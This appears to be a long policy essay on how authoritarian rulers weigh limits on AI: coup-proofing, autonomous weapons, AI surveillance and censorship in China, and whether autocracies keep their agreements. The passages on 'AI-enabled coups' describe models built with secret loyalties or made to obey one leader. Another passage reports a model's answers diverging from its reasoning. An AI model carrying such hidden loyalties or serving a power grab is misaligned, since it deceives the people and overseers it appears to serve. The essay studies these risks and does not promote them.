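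Coup-proofing reduces fighting power. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, explains that rival forces take resources from the regular army and make it harder for units to coordinate. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, found that the more a country coup-proofs relative to its opponent, the worse it does on the battlefield. They attribute this to weaker leadership, less initiative and poor coordination between units.

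Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) follows particular armies through their wars, which avoids the objection that coup-prone countries may have bad armies for other reasons. Iraq is her clearest case. After a run of defeats by Iran, Saddam loosened his controls on the army, allowing more training and promoting more capable officers. In April 1988 the army retook the Faw peninsula in under two days, though chemical weapons and Iranian exhaustion also helped.

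McMahon and Slantchev disagree with the common view that rulers deliberately choose incompetent officers because they are loyal. They argue that a competent general costs the ruler nothing extra, while resources are expensive, so the ruler does better to appoint a competent general and give him less. This makes sense within the model, where the only danger is a coup that the ruler can predict, but a real ruler may not know how much he can safely give.

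Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016) argue in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* that rulers who weaken their armies to prevent coups compensate by pursuing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and forming alliances. AI weapons could fill the same role if a few trusted people could operate them. In that case, the rulers who had weakened their armies most would have the strongest reasons to refuse limits on AI weapons.

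### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Soldiers sometimes refuse orders, and rulers have fallen because of it. On 22 December 1989 the Romanian army sided with the protesters, and three days later a firing squad shot the country's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu.

Autonomous weapons would appeal to a ruler who doubts the loyalty of their security forces. *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, notes that nobody has to wonder whether such a weapon will keep supporting a policy or ask for a bigger share of the spoils. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways human security forces can check a government. The forces can overthrow it or stand aside while others do, and individual members can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both checks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the extreme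 case, in which a dictator has an automated army and police of drones and robots that always obey.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, loyal machines would strengthen the palace guard. Suppose they raise the guard's strength from 1 to 4 while the outside threat stays at 1. Replacing s/(s + 1) with s/(s + 4) in the formula raises the strongest army the ruler can safely allow from 2.2 to 6. He would be much better defended against both foreigners and his own officers. The gain is greatest for a ruler who has had to hold his army back, which describes personalist rulers better than it does a politburo that trusts its commissars.

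There is some evidence on who acquires armed drones, but little on why. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) covers every country from 1994 to 2019 and finds that regime type made no significant difference until 2010. From 2011 non-democracies were significantly more likely to get armed drones, and Horowitz and colleagues attribute this to China starting to export them. Autocracies bought them once they had a willing seller, but that doesn't show whether they distrusted their soldiers, wanted to fight insurgents or liked the price. Armed drones of that period also needed human crews, so their spread is weak evidence about demand for weapons that don't.

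### The new insiders

Automated forces would still depend on people. Engineers write and update the software, companies supply the chips and communications, and somebody holds the credentials that authorize commands. A ruler who replaces 10,000 guards with machines may come to depend on 50 technicians whose work he can't judge.

Suppliers can also refuse to help. In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to switch on its Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and Elon Musk declined. If a dictator's palace guard relies on drones that run on a foreign company's network or a foreign patron's software, that supplier can stop the guard from using them.

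Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to cooperate, and that sufficiently capable AI would remove that need. A head of state or a company chief could deploy AI systems that obey only him. Developers could build in secret loyalties, so that systems which appear to serve the government actually serve someone else. A small group could also keep to itself the AI capabilities most useful for a coup, such as hacking or planning. The paper's proposed remedies include auditing models for hidden loyalties, training models to refuse to help with coups, and having governments buy from several developers.

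A major concern about AI and coups is that leaders could use AI to escape democratic checks. A dictator who has already escaped them has more reason to fear secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions that make an AI system serve someone else. Informers can watch a disloyal colonel's friends, conversations and bank account. Finding a hidden instruction in a large model is far harder, and the people best qualified to look may be the ones who put it there. Buying from several developers would help him too. It would be a form of counterbalancing, in which rulers divide their forces into rival units to prevent coups. It might also have the same drawback, since systems designed to check each other are unlikely to fight well together.

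A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* adds that whoever seizes power with AI has to trust it, and can't easily use humans to keep it under control. The same would be true of a ruler who had dismissed the soldiers he distrusted. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and predicts that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because machines cannot really be loyal and governments cannot punish them. This seems too strong, since a ruler needs obedience rather than loyalty, and he can test and replace machines more freely than officers. But rulers do control officers largely through fear, which would not stop a machine from following the wrong instructions.

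Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, suggests that AI could also help a leader by producing new elites whose success depends on their relationship with him, which would give him more room to maneuver against the old elites. Kaire points to Xi's China, where one of Xi's closest allies heads the Central Science and Technology Commission and the state promotes firms that follow Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this goes.

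A ruler's enemies can also get cheap drones. Attackers used two drones carrying explosives against Nicolás Maduro at a parade in Caracas in 2018. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) argues that drones have made civil wars easier to start, longer and deadlier.

### Keeping the last word

Rulers who fear coups like to make decisions themselves, which works against some uses of AI. A machine that decides on its own whether to open fire has the discretion that such a ruler tries to deny his colonels. He might still want a great deal of automation. A drone swarm that strikes only on his order, without a chain of officers who could delay or alter that order, would increase his personal control.

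A pledge to keep weapons under human control restricts weapons that make their own decisions but not swarms that follow orders, particularly if the pledge does not specify which human must be in control. Xi would give up little under the definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons that China proposed at the UN, just as he gave up little in the nuclear pledge he made with Biden. A weapon must meet several conditions at once to count as unacceptable, and one of them is that nobody can stop it after it has started, which would make it useless to a ruler who fears a coup.

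### Xi and his generals

Mao wrote in 1938 that the party commands the gun and must never let the gun command the party. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) still owes loyalty to the party, not the state, and political commissars serve alongside its commanders. In 2017 the party added the "chairman responsibility system" to its constitution, which gives Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, final authority over the armed forces.

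The case against Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli was about this authority. *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) quotes the PLA's newspaper, which accused them of having "seriously trampled on and undermined" it. The two men lost their seats on the state commission on 28 August, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026), and the party had expelled them by late September. Zhang Shengmin, the general who remains beside Xi, oversees discipline within the armed forces. The party promoted him to the Politburo in October, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

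Lin and colleagues built a database of the purges up to February 2026. Of 47 men who were full generals in 2022 or reached that rank afterwards, they list 41 as purged or potentially purged. Of the 35 officers Xi himself had promoted to that rank since 2020, 29 are on the list. Many cases are only potential purges, as 65 of the 101 officers in the whole database were missing from meetings they should have attended. Corruption and poor performance explain some of the cases, but Xi appears to have been unable to choose generals he could go on trusting.

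The effects on the army look like those that research on coup-proofing would predict, though they are modest so far. In 2024 China began large exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of the events that provoked them. In 2025, after purges in the command responsible for Taiwan, the delay was 19 days in April and 12 in December. Joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 to 6, and none of the remaining ones were complex exercises involving several services. Routine activity around Taiwan and in the South China Sea still increased over the year. Of 52 key posts, Lin and colleagues found confirmed holders for 11 and acting ones for another 23, and they doubt whether acting commanders could handle an unexpected accident or crisis. A hotline for AI incidents would be of limited use if the officer who answered it were afraid to make decisions.

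Xi's experience with his generals gives him an obvious motive to prefer machines, but the purges provide no direct evidence that he does. If anything, they suggest that corruption would persist in a more automated force. The hardest-hit service was the Rocket Force, which operates China's nuclear missiles and relies more on expensive equipment than on masses of troops. All four of its past commanders fell in the purges, and corruption in buying that equipment was a major reason. Makers of autonomous weapons would deal with similar procurement officers. The commanders of the newer cyberspace, aerospace and information forces had kept their jobs as of February 2026, but those forces date only from 2024, so their officers had had little time to get into trouble.

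China's behaviour fits the claim about centralised command better. A leader who removes his top general for undermining his authority is unlikely to let a general or a program decide when to use nuclear weapons.

### Putin, Wagner and the drone units

In June 2023 a private army turned on the Russian government that paid for it. The Wagner Group, led by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, had done much of the fighting for Bakhmut. That month the defence ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence. He refused, took over the army's headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow, then called it off after a deal brokered by Belarus's president. He died in a plane crash two months later, and Putin ordered members of volunteer units to swear an oath to Russia. The head of the National Guard announced that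 the Guard would get tanks.

Russia's drone units have followed a similar but gentler path. Many began with volunteers and crowdfunded equipment, and the defence ministry has since brought drone warfare under central units and, in 2025, a separate branch of the armed forces. Some independent specialists fared badly. In September 2024 two well-known drone operators died in an infantry assault near Pokrovsk. They had recorded a video accusing their commander of breaking up their unit and sending them there. The defence minister ordered an inquiry.

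These changes are weak evidence of coup-proofing, because Ukraine created its own branch for unmanned systems a year earlier and had faced no mutiny like Prigozhin's. A war that depends on drones gives any government reason to standardise them. The pressure for autonomy also has little to do with loyalty. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites an estimate that about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because of jamming or lack of range, which is a strong incentive to let software steer the last stretch. Software that steers a drone does not necessarily choose its target, and most drones in the war still have a human pilot. For now, relative power and mistrust explain Russia's drone policy well enough, though fear of a coup helps to explain its treatment of Wagner.

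### Limits to resist and limits to welcome

A ruler who fears a coup should object most to limits on the forces that protect him personally. These might include a ban on autonomous weapons that covered guard units and interior troops, or a rule requiring several officials to approve each use of force. He should also resist disclosing who holds the access keys to his military systems, since the list would be as useful to plotters as to foreigners. A cap on training large models would hurt him if he needed a domestic model to avoid depending on a foreign supplier.

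The UN talks on autonomous weapons are less threatening to an autocrat's hold on power than they look. They take place under a convention that covers armed conflict and excludes riots and other internal disturbances, so a ban negotiated there would bind the army but largely not the police.

An authoritarian ruler should welcome rules that reserve decisions for the top, such as human control over nuclear weapons or a ban on weapons that nobody can recall. If the foreign threat is moderate, limits on the regular army's long-range autonomous weapons could also suit him, because he would want to hold the army back anyway. If the threat is grave, McMahon and Slantchev's model suggests that he can arm the generals without much fear of them, and he will resist such limits for the same reasons as any other government at war. In either case, licensing AI developers at home is attractive because it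 lets him identify the new insiders.

An autocrat doesn't need a treaty to weaken his own army. Qaddafi, who had taken power in a coup, deliberately kept Libya's army weak for most of his 42-year rule, without any foreign government asking him to. An agreement adds a matching limit on the autocrat's rival and gives him a way to explain to his generals why they aren't getting the weapons.

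## AI surveillance and censorship as a reason to keep AI unrestricted

Loyal soldiers, or machines that do their job, help a ruler once crowds are in the streets, but he would rather stop protests from being organised. AI may be more useful to him for preventing protests than for fighting wars. Limits on AI could therefore weaken his control at home, and a lower risk of war might not make up for that.

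### What AI makes cheaper

Watching a whole population used to take an enormous staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people and ran well over 150,000 informers in a country of about 16 million. Most of them spent their time listening, reading, filing and following people, and software can now do much of that work.

Identifying people is the most mature use of AI surveillance. Russian police, for example, traced the activist Nikolay Glukhin through the Moscow metro's surveillance system after he staged a one-man protest in 2019 (Anastasopoulos and Lian, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, 2026).

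Police also want advance warning of protests. *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), a Financial Times investigation that drew on more than a dozen procurement documents, reports that Chinese local governments are buying systems that analyse behaviour and try to predict unrest. Security Today's *China is building the world's largest AI-powered surveillance system* describes cameras that flag crowds and let an officer search footage by typing a phrase such as "woman in a red hat". Dissent isn't the only motive, since The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* traces the push to a 2024 directive that followed violent attacks.

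Censorship involves far more text than people could read. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found in *The party's AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, that AI now carries out much of China's online censorship and deletes banned material within seconds. Chinese law requires companies to censor their own platforms, so businesses bear much of the cost, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship software to smaller firms.

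AI can also help a government hand out benefits and punishments person by person. During the pandemic, a Chinese resident's phone showed a green, yellow or red health code, which could determine whether they could travel or even leave home. In 2022, Anastasopoulos and Lian recount, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest during a run on rural banks. Blocking travel this way is much cheaper than sending police to the protest.

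### Police contracts and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China, provides the best evidence that AI suppresses protest. It combines data on 9,267 reported episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, and the software releases of 7,837 facial-recognition firms.

Beraja and colleagues first tested whether unrest leads police to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Prefectures prone to unrest might have been buying more anyway, so the researchers also used the weather. On days when there is unrest elsewhere in China, local rain or thunder affects whether it breaks out in a given prefecture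 but has little to do with what the police there were already planning to buy. This method gave a larger effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

Police buy AI where there is already trouble, so it is harder to test whether the purchases worked. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at how often weather that favours unrest led to it. A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. Police forces that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks.

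The contracts also made the suppliers more innovative. Two years after its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. Some of the extra software was for commercial customers, and the suppliers became about three times as likely to start exporting.

The evidence that police buy AI after unrest is stronger than the evidence that the AI works. In the basic version of the test, the one-quarter reduction is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, but it is significant at the usual 5 percent level when the test controls for population. The unrest includes demands and threats as well as protests, and most of it was local and posed no danger to Xi. Beraja and colleagues say they are not claiming that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

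### From welfare to arrests

A dictator doesn't know which of his citizens hate him, because they have good reason to hide it. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that this ignorance benefits ordinary people. A ruler who can't tell radicals from moderates has to spend on things everyone values, such as hospitals and schools, so that the moderates stay at home when the radicals call for protest. If surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them costs less than keeping everyone content. Better information should therefore lead to more arrests and less generous public services.

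Xu studied the Golden Shield Project, which China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels and stations and to internet monitoring. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the trip. Counties with a completed system spent 11.6 percent more on public security than counties without one, or 3.6 percent more by a more cautious estimate.

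The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. These had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties. The average was 0.13, so the number nearly doubled. Welfare spending, agricultural spending and the number of hospital beds all grew more slowly in counties with surveillance. By 2017 the difference in prisoners had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have locked up most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide.

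Most of these systems predate modern AI, so Xu's results are about information in general. They still show what a ruler might lose if limits on AI applied to his police. A ruler who has relied on targeted arrests instead of public spending would have to pay for wider support again, which he may be unable to do if he is short of money.

### Language models as censors and detectives

Chinese law requires chatbots to censor themselves. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, developers must pass a security assessment before releasing a chatbot to the public. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan, a Chinese model, refused 60 percent of the time and DeepSeek about 36 percent, while no foreign model refused more than 3 percent.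 One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the jailed winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu caution that they haven't proved that regulation caused the difference between Chinese and foreign models, though the difference was much smaller on less sensitive questions.

Earlier research on Chinese censorship found that human censors tolerate a lot of criticism but quickly remove anything that could help people organise. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found the same priority in Chinese models. These models refused requests about China far more often than otherwise identical requests about a foreign or fictional place. They also often refused to help organise peaceful rallies in support of the government. They were less selective than the state's own censors, refusing some requests for criticism that had nothing to do with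 organising.

Some censorship is harder to notice than a refusal. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found that outright refusals were rare, but the model's final answer often differed from its reasoning when a prompt mentioned the Chinese government or called for mobilisation.

Police are buying language models as well. In The New York Times' *China's security state sells an AI dream*, a representative of iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, said its software recognised 202 Chinese dialects and could help officers analyse emergency calls and detect when someone was referring to a crime indirectly. Ryan and colleagues report that the state is funding models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, for which there is little commercial demand, to monitor what people say in those languages. The state is also pushing courts to let AI recommend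 criminal sentences.

Much of this evidence consists of sales pitches and purchase orders, which show what police want and what companies promise, but not whether the systems can predict unrest. Ryan and colleagues read more than 100 job advertisements for online censors and concluded that companies still need people for political and cultural judgement, though they expect better technology to reduce that need.

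### Punishing the innocent or missing opponents

Any system that scores people for risk needs a cut-off. If the police set it low, they will harass many innocent people, and if they set it high, they will miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that better AI cannot remove it, because real opponents are rare. The first row of the table works out their example, in which a 99 percent accurate system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. The second row uses invented figures for a stricter cut-off, and the third adds a second, equally accurate check.

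| One million people, ten real opponents | Opponents caught | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Low cut-off | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| High cut-off | 7 | 1,000 |
| Low cut-off, then a second check | 9.8 | 100 |

With the low cut-off, only about one flagged person in a thousand is a real opponent.

This arithmetic is right, but the false positives are a smaller problem for a dictator than they look, because police don't have to arrest everyone the system flags. Applied to China's 1.4 billion people, the system would flag 14 million innocent people. Spending ten minutes on each would occupy about 1,300 officers for a year, and China has around two million police. Doing this every day would take almost 300,000 officers, which is a real burden, but language models could do much of the first reading. The second check in the table helps a lot, although the calculation assumes that the two checks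 make unrelated mistakes. If the system flags a plumber because he keeps visiting an activist's flat, another model with the same data will probably flag him too.

Police also rarely start by searching the whole population. They usually know some activists already and want to find their friends. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming a suspect's identity and sorting leads for human officers. Their argument is strongest against the idea that AI can pick out future rebels from millions of people with no record.

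Anastasopoulos and Lian also describe what happens when the errors pile up. For nearly three years, Chinese officials rigidly enforced pandemic rules, using health codes that sent people into quarantine with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal. Protests broke out in several cities in November 2022, and on 7 December the government dropped many of the rules, though it also detained some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern threshold whiplash. But the protests ended and the party stayed in power, so the episode could also be read as a government correcting a mistake in time.

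Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, point out that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising as surveillance has spread. They acknowledge that there might have been even more protests without surveillance, so the rise doesn't show that it fails. Many of the protests are about unpaid wages or seized land, and a ruler can tolerate those as long as they stay separate from one another.

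Iran is a more serious warning for rulers, because surveillance there could not replace soldiers who were willing to shoot. The government installed AI cameras to catch women breaking the dress code, yet people protested in all 31 provinces in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

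### What the ruler's models never learn

Prediction depends on data, and people living under a dictatorship produce bad data because they pretend to be content, use coded language, leave their phones at home or say nothing. Local officials may also hide unrest to look competent, or exaggerate it to look vigilant. Censorship makes the data even worse. Pan and Xu note that decades of deletions have left little material about collective action in the Chinese text that developers use to train models.

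*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could make dictators more dangerous by feeding their own beliefs back to them. In a democracy, people harmed by a biased algorithm can complain, sue or vote, so the error has some chance of coming to light. In an autocracy they keep quiet, and the ruler takes their silence as approval. If he relies on AI to judge the public mood, the models will learn from data that his own repression has distorted, and their output will look more precise than any informer's report.

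*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how rational rulers end up in this position. Repression makes a ruler safer for now but worsens what he can expect if he later loses power (the F of the earlier worked example). With more to lose, he chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, so he makes worse decisions. By making repression easier, AI could worsen his prospects after office and so make him harder to bargain with, even if he isn't misinformed.

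Farrell and colleagues' argument holds better for some questions than for others. The kind of surveillance Xu studied records what people do, such as booking a train or meeting someone, which is harder to fake than an opinion. The police can also keep the posts that censors delete and train their own models on them. So a ruler may know who is organising a strike in one city without knowing how his people would react to a war or a collapse in house prices.

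A ruler's willingness to accept an AI arms treaty depends on what he knows about both organisers and public opinion. If AI surveillance helps his police find organisers, he has a tool worth protecting. If the same system also leads him to believe that the public adores him and would gladly bear a long war, he will underestimate the danger that a limit on AI weapons is supposed to reduce.

### Which limits would reach the police

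A ban on one kind of autonomous weapon wouldn't affect surveillance much, but a limit on the chips and models behind the weapons would, because the police depend on the same ones. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that both the Chinese army and the police are exploring DeepSeek's models, although the army is divided on how useful they are. The army and the police also share some suppliers, and Beraja and colleagues' results suggest that police contracts help companies develop software for other customers.

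How much a compute limit would hurt the police depends on what it counts. A cap on the size of a single training run would barely touch them at first, since they mostly use existing models, and copies of those would still work. Some of the new cameras run their software on chips inside the camera, which no count of data centres would include. A cap on a country's total supply of advanced chips would do much more harm, because the police would have to compete for computing time with the army and private companies. (The ruler would also worry about what inspectors might see in the data centres.)

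In the earlier worked example, a party ruler accepted a limit because it raised his chance of lasting five years from 0.770 to 0.786. If the limit also deprived his police of AI that had been preventing a quarter of all unrest, in line with Beraja and colleagues' figure for facial recognition, his risk of an uprising would rise from 0.05 to 0.067. His chance of survival with the deal would then be 0.772, so he would only just accept. If AI and cameras together had been preventing half of all unrest, the risk would rise to 0.10 and his chance of survival would fall to 0.744, so he would refuse. This stretches the evidence a long way, since few of the episodes Beraja and colleagues studied came anywhere near an uprising. But it suggests that the effect on policing could decide whether a ruler accepts when he is otherwise close to doing so.

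Personalist rulers probably have more to lose from limits on AI than party rulers do. The Chinese Communist Party has neighbourhood committees and local officials throughout the country, and it watched people long before it had AI. Carrozza and colleagues argue that AI most helps governments that lack such a network, because they can buy a finished surveillance system. A ruler who buys one wouldn't mind a cap on training models, since he trains none, but he would object strongly to controls on what China or anyone else may sell him.

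### Leaving the police out

Negotiators could try to win a ruler's consent by exempting domestic uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which China and Russia both joined, set a precedent by forbidding armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare while letting police use it for riot control. Many governments, including democracies, wanted to keep tear gas for their police.

A similar exemption for AI would be harder to limit to policing, because a police data centre could also train a military model, whereas tear gas is of little use against an army. A rival would therefore want to inspect the exempt centres, and the ruler would face the exposure that the exemption was meant to prevent. A cap on very large training runs by anyone, with no rules on how governments use models below the cap, would probably be more workable. The police would keep nearly everything they have now, and nobody would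 need to decide whether a given computer belonged to them.

If a ruler rejected a compute limit but accepted the same limit with an exemption for domestic policing, that would be good evidence that he had refused out of fear for his own position. A ruler who cared only about his state's power relative to other states would gain nothing from the exemption, unless he planned to use the police as cover for military work.

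The exemption would have a moral drawback, and the people it harmed would have no say in the talks. They might not lose much protection, since Anastasopoulos and Lian say that neither Washington nor Beijing has prioritized limiting AI repression. They would also benefit from a lower risk of war. But an explicit exemption would let a government say that the world had agreed to what it was doing. The Strategist's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* argues that definitions of AI safety should cover abuse by governments, and a treaty that left such abuse out would settle on a narrower definition.

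Governments also tend to stretch exemptions. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an opioid gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and about 130 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. Russia regarded this as law enforcement, which the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts. The Convention's members did not vote until 2021, over Russian objections, that releasing such chemicals as an aerosol falls outside that exemption.

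Offering advanced chips as a side payment would be worse than an exemption because the chips would strengthen the police, while an exemption would leave them as they are. If Xu is right, more people would go to prison as a result. Negotiators could instead offer benefits with less obvious uses in repression, such as trade in farm goods or aircraft parts.

### Censorship as a reason for limits

Rulers who want AI for their police may fear its use by everyone else. Censors can delete a post, but a chatbot writes new text for each user, and nobody can check it all beforehand. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* stresses how unpredictable this text is. China has responded by licensing chatbots. Under a 2025 national standard that Ryan and colleagues describe, developers must test a model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk.

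The Chinese government calls this work "AI safety." Ryan and colleagues explain that the term there covers social stability and regime security, so Chinese and Western officials can agree on it while meaning different things. The meanings partly overlap. An AI system that stopped obeying its operators would alarm the party as much as anyone, and officials who already test chatbots for forbidden opinions could add tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. Because China already requires approval before release, it would give up less by agreeing to such tests than a country that doesn't.

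Most of these fears only give a ruler reasons to control AI at home, which he can do without a treaty. The exception is the fear of foreign models. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports that China's Ministry of State Security has warned about the risks of foreign AI. A government can block a foreign website, but once a foreign company publishes a model's weights (the file that lets anyone run it), people can share copies and run them offline. Only other governments can stop companies abroad from publishing weights. An authoritarian ruler might therefore sincerely support a ban on publishing the weights of very capable models. Some Western safety researchers also want such a ban, because they worry that terrorists could use the models. Democracies would find it much harder to accept a version that let each government decide what foreign chatbots may tell its citizens.

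The wish to keep AI unrestricted for surveillance and censorship seems fairly weak in China at the moment. The government still lets Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, even though anyone abroad can retrain them to remove the refusals. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a newfound confidence among China's leaders after DeepSeek's success early that year. ChinaTalk had already found that the best Chinese models trailed close behind ChatGPT on questions that didn't trigger censorship. Chinese state-controlled media also influences language models, since Fortune (2026) reports on research that found it in the data developers use to train them.

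Chinese censors haven't fully stopped models from answering prohibited questions. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to trick into answering.

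## Audience costs and whether autocracies keep the agreements they sign

A ruler who finds a limit on AI useful still has to convince other governments that he will keep it. They can't see most of what his engineers do, so they have to consider what he would lose by cheating. Cheating could bring sanctions or lead a rival to start building again, and it could also weaken him at home. An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public threat or promise, and political scientists have argued for more than thirty years about which leaders can incur one.

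### How a public threat becomes believable

The idea of audience costs began as an explanation of threats. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, considered two governments in a dispute that could end in war. Each knows how far it would go but not how far the other would. Talking in private doesn't help much, because a leader who is bluffing will make the same claims as one who isn't.

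A public threat is more informative if people at home will punish the leader for abandoning it. Fearon models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment, and a leader loses more by backing down the longer the confrontation lasts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader would lose 0.3 by fighting and nothing by backing down at once. If each week of public confrontation adds 0.05 to the loss from backing down, the two losses would be equal after six weeks, and from then on he would rather fight. If a weaker audience at home added only 0.01 a week, he could keep bluffing for 30 weeks.

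Leaders who aren't serious should therefore drop out early, so the ones who remain are more likely to mean it. A leader can also reach the point where he would rather fight than back down, and a rival who sees this should concede. If both leaders reach that point, they fight. Fearon concludes that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and that military strength has no direct effect once the crisis has begun, because both governments took it into account when they decided to enter. He expects democracies to have stronger audiences and so to signal their intentions more clearly than autocracies.

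### Insiders as an audience

Weeks argued in a 2008 article that this underrates how vulnerable most dictators are. A ruler's insiders can punish him, as voters can punish an elected leader, provided that they can act together against him, that they think worse of him for backing down than for never having made the threat, and that foreigners can see he is at risk.

The main difficulty for officials who want to move against a ruler is acting together. An official who acts alone will probably go to prison or worse, so he needs to know that others will join him, and he can only find out by asking. Asking is dangerous if the ruler controls the secret police. Khrushchev did not control the KGB, and the men who removed him in 1964 waited until they had its support. Officials also need to expect that their own careers will survive the ruler's fall. Nearly all the top Soviet officials kept their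 positions when Khrushchev fell. Haile Selassie of Ethiopia, by contrast, raised many of his most trusted ministers from obscurity, so their careers depended on his.

Foreigners usually have little trouble seeing whether a ruler is at risk. *The Times* of London reported on Khrushchev's political troubles both before and after the Cuban missile crisis, while nobody had reason to think that Kim Il Sung faced any real challenge.

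To test this, Weeks used records of 1,582 military disputes between 1946 and 1999. She reasoned that a government that believes a threat should be less likely to respond militarily. She estimated how often threats from each kind of regime met a military response, after allowing for relative power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute.

| Regime making the challenge | Chance that the target responded militarily |
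|---|---|
| Stable democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party regime | about 27% |
| Monarchy run by an extended royal family | about 27% |
| Military regime | 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

Single-party regimes did as well as democracies, while personalist regimes were about 1.8 times as likely to meet resistance. The estimate for military regimes is too uncertain to rule out that they also do as well as democracies.

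The classification matters for the countries in today's AI talks. Iran after 1979 and Russia in the 1990s fall into a leftover category of mixed regimes, whose challenges also met resistance about 27 percent of the time. The data end before Putin became president. China counts as a single-party regime. If Xi now controls appointments and the security services himself, Weeks's theory implies that other governments should find his threats less believable than his predecessors'.

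### Do leaders really pay these costs?

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in the histories of crises since 1945, including Suez, the war between China and India, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders mostly avoid threats that would commit them to act. They warn of grave consequences without saying what or when, so they can claim later that the threat didn't cover what happened, or that a small gesture fulfilled it. The public also seems to care more about whether a policy is good than about whether the leader has been consistent. Snyder and Borghard found no case of a dovish public punishing a leader just for failing to carry out a threat. In the few crises where audience costs played some part, the public already wanted a hard line before the leader made any threat.

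The statistical evidence has problems too. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser 2012) found that the data sets most researchers had used contained few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. Many of the disputes are incidents such as border clashes or a navy seizing a fishing boat. Counting military responses is also an odd way to measure success, since a government can refuse a demand without responding militarily. Weeks used the same kind of records and the same measure, so these criticisms apply to her results for autocracies as much as to the older results for democracies.

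Defenders of the theory reply that audience costs are hard to observe because leaders who would face them take care to avoid them. Historians will therefore find few punished leaders, even if fear of punishment is shaping what leaders do. In survey experiments by Michael Tomz, Americans disapproved more of a hypothetical president who made a threat and backed down than of one who had stayed out. Potter and Baum defend the theory by arguing that democracies differ. Using 35 years of disputes, they find that a democracy's threats are credible only if it has both widespread media and a robust opposition, because otherwise voters never hear about a leader's blunder.

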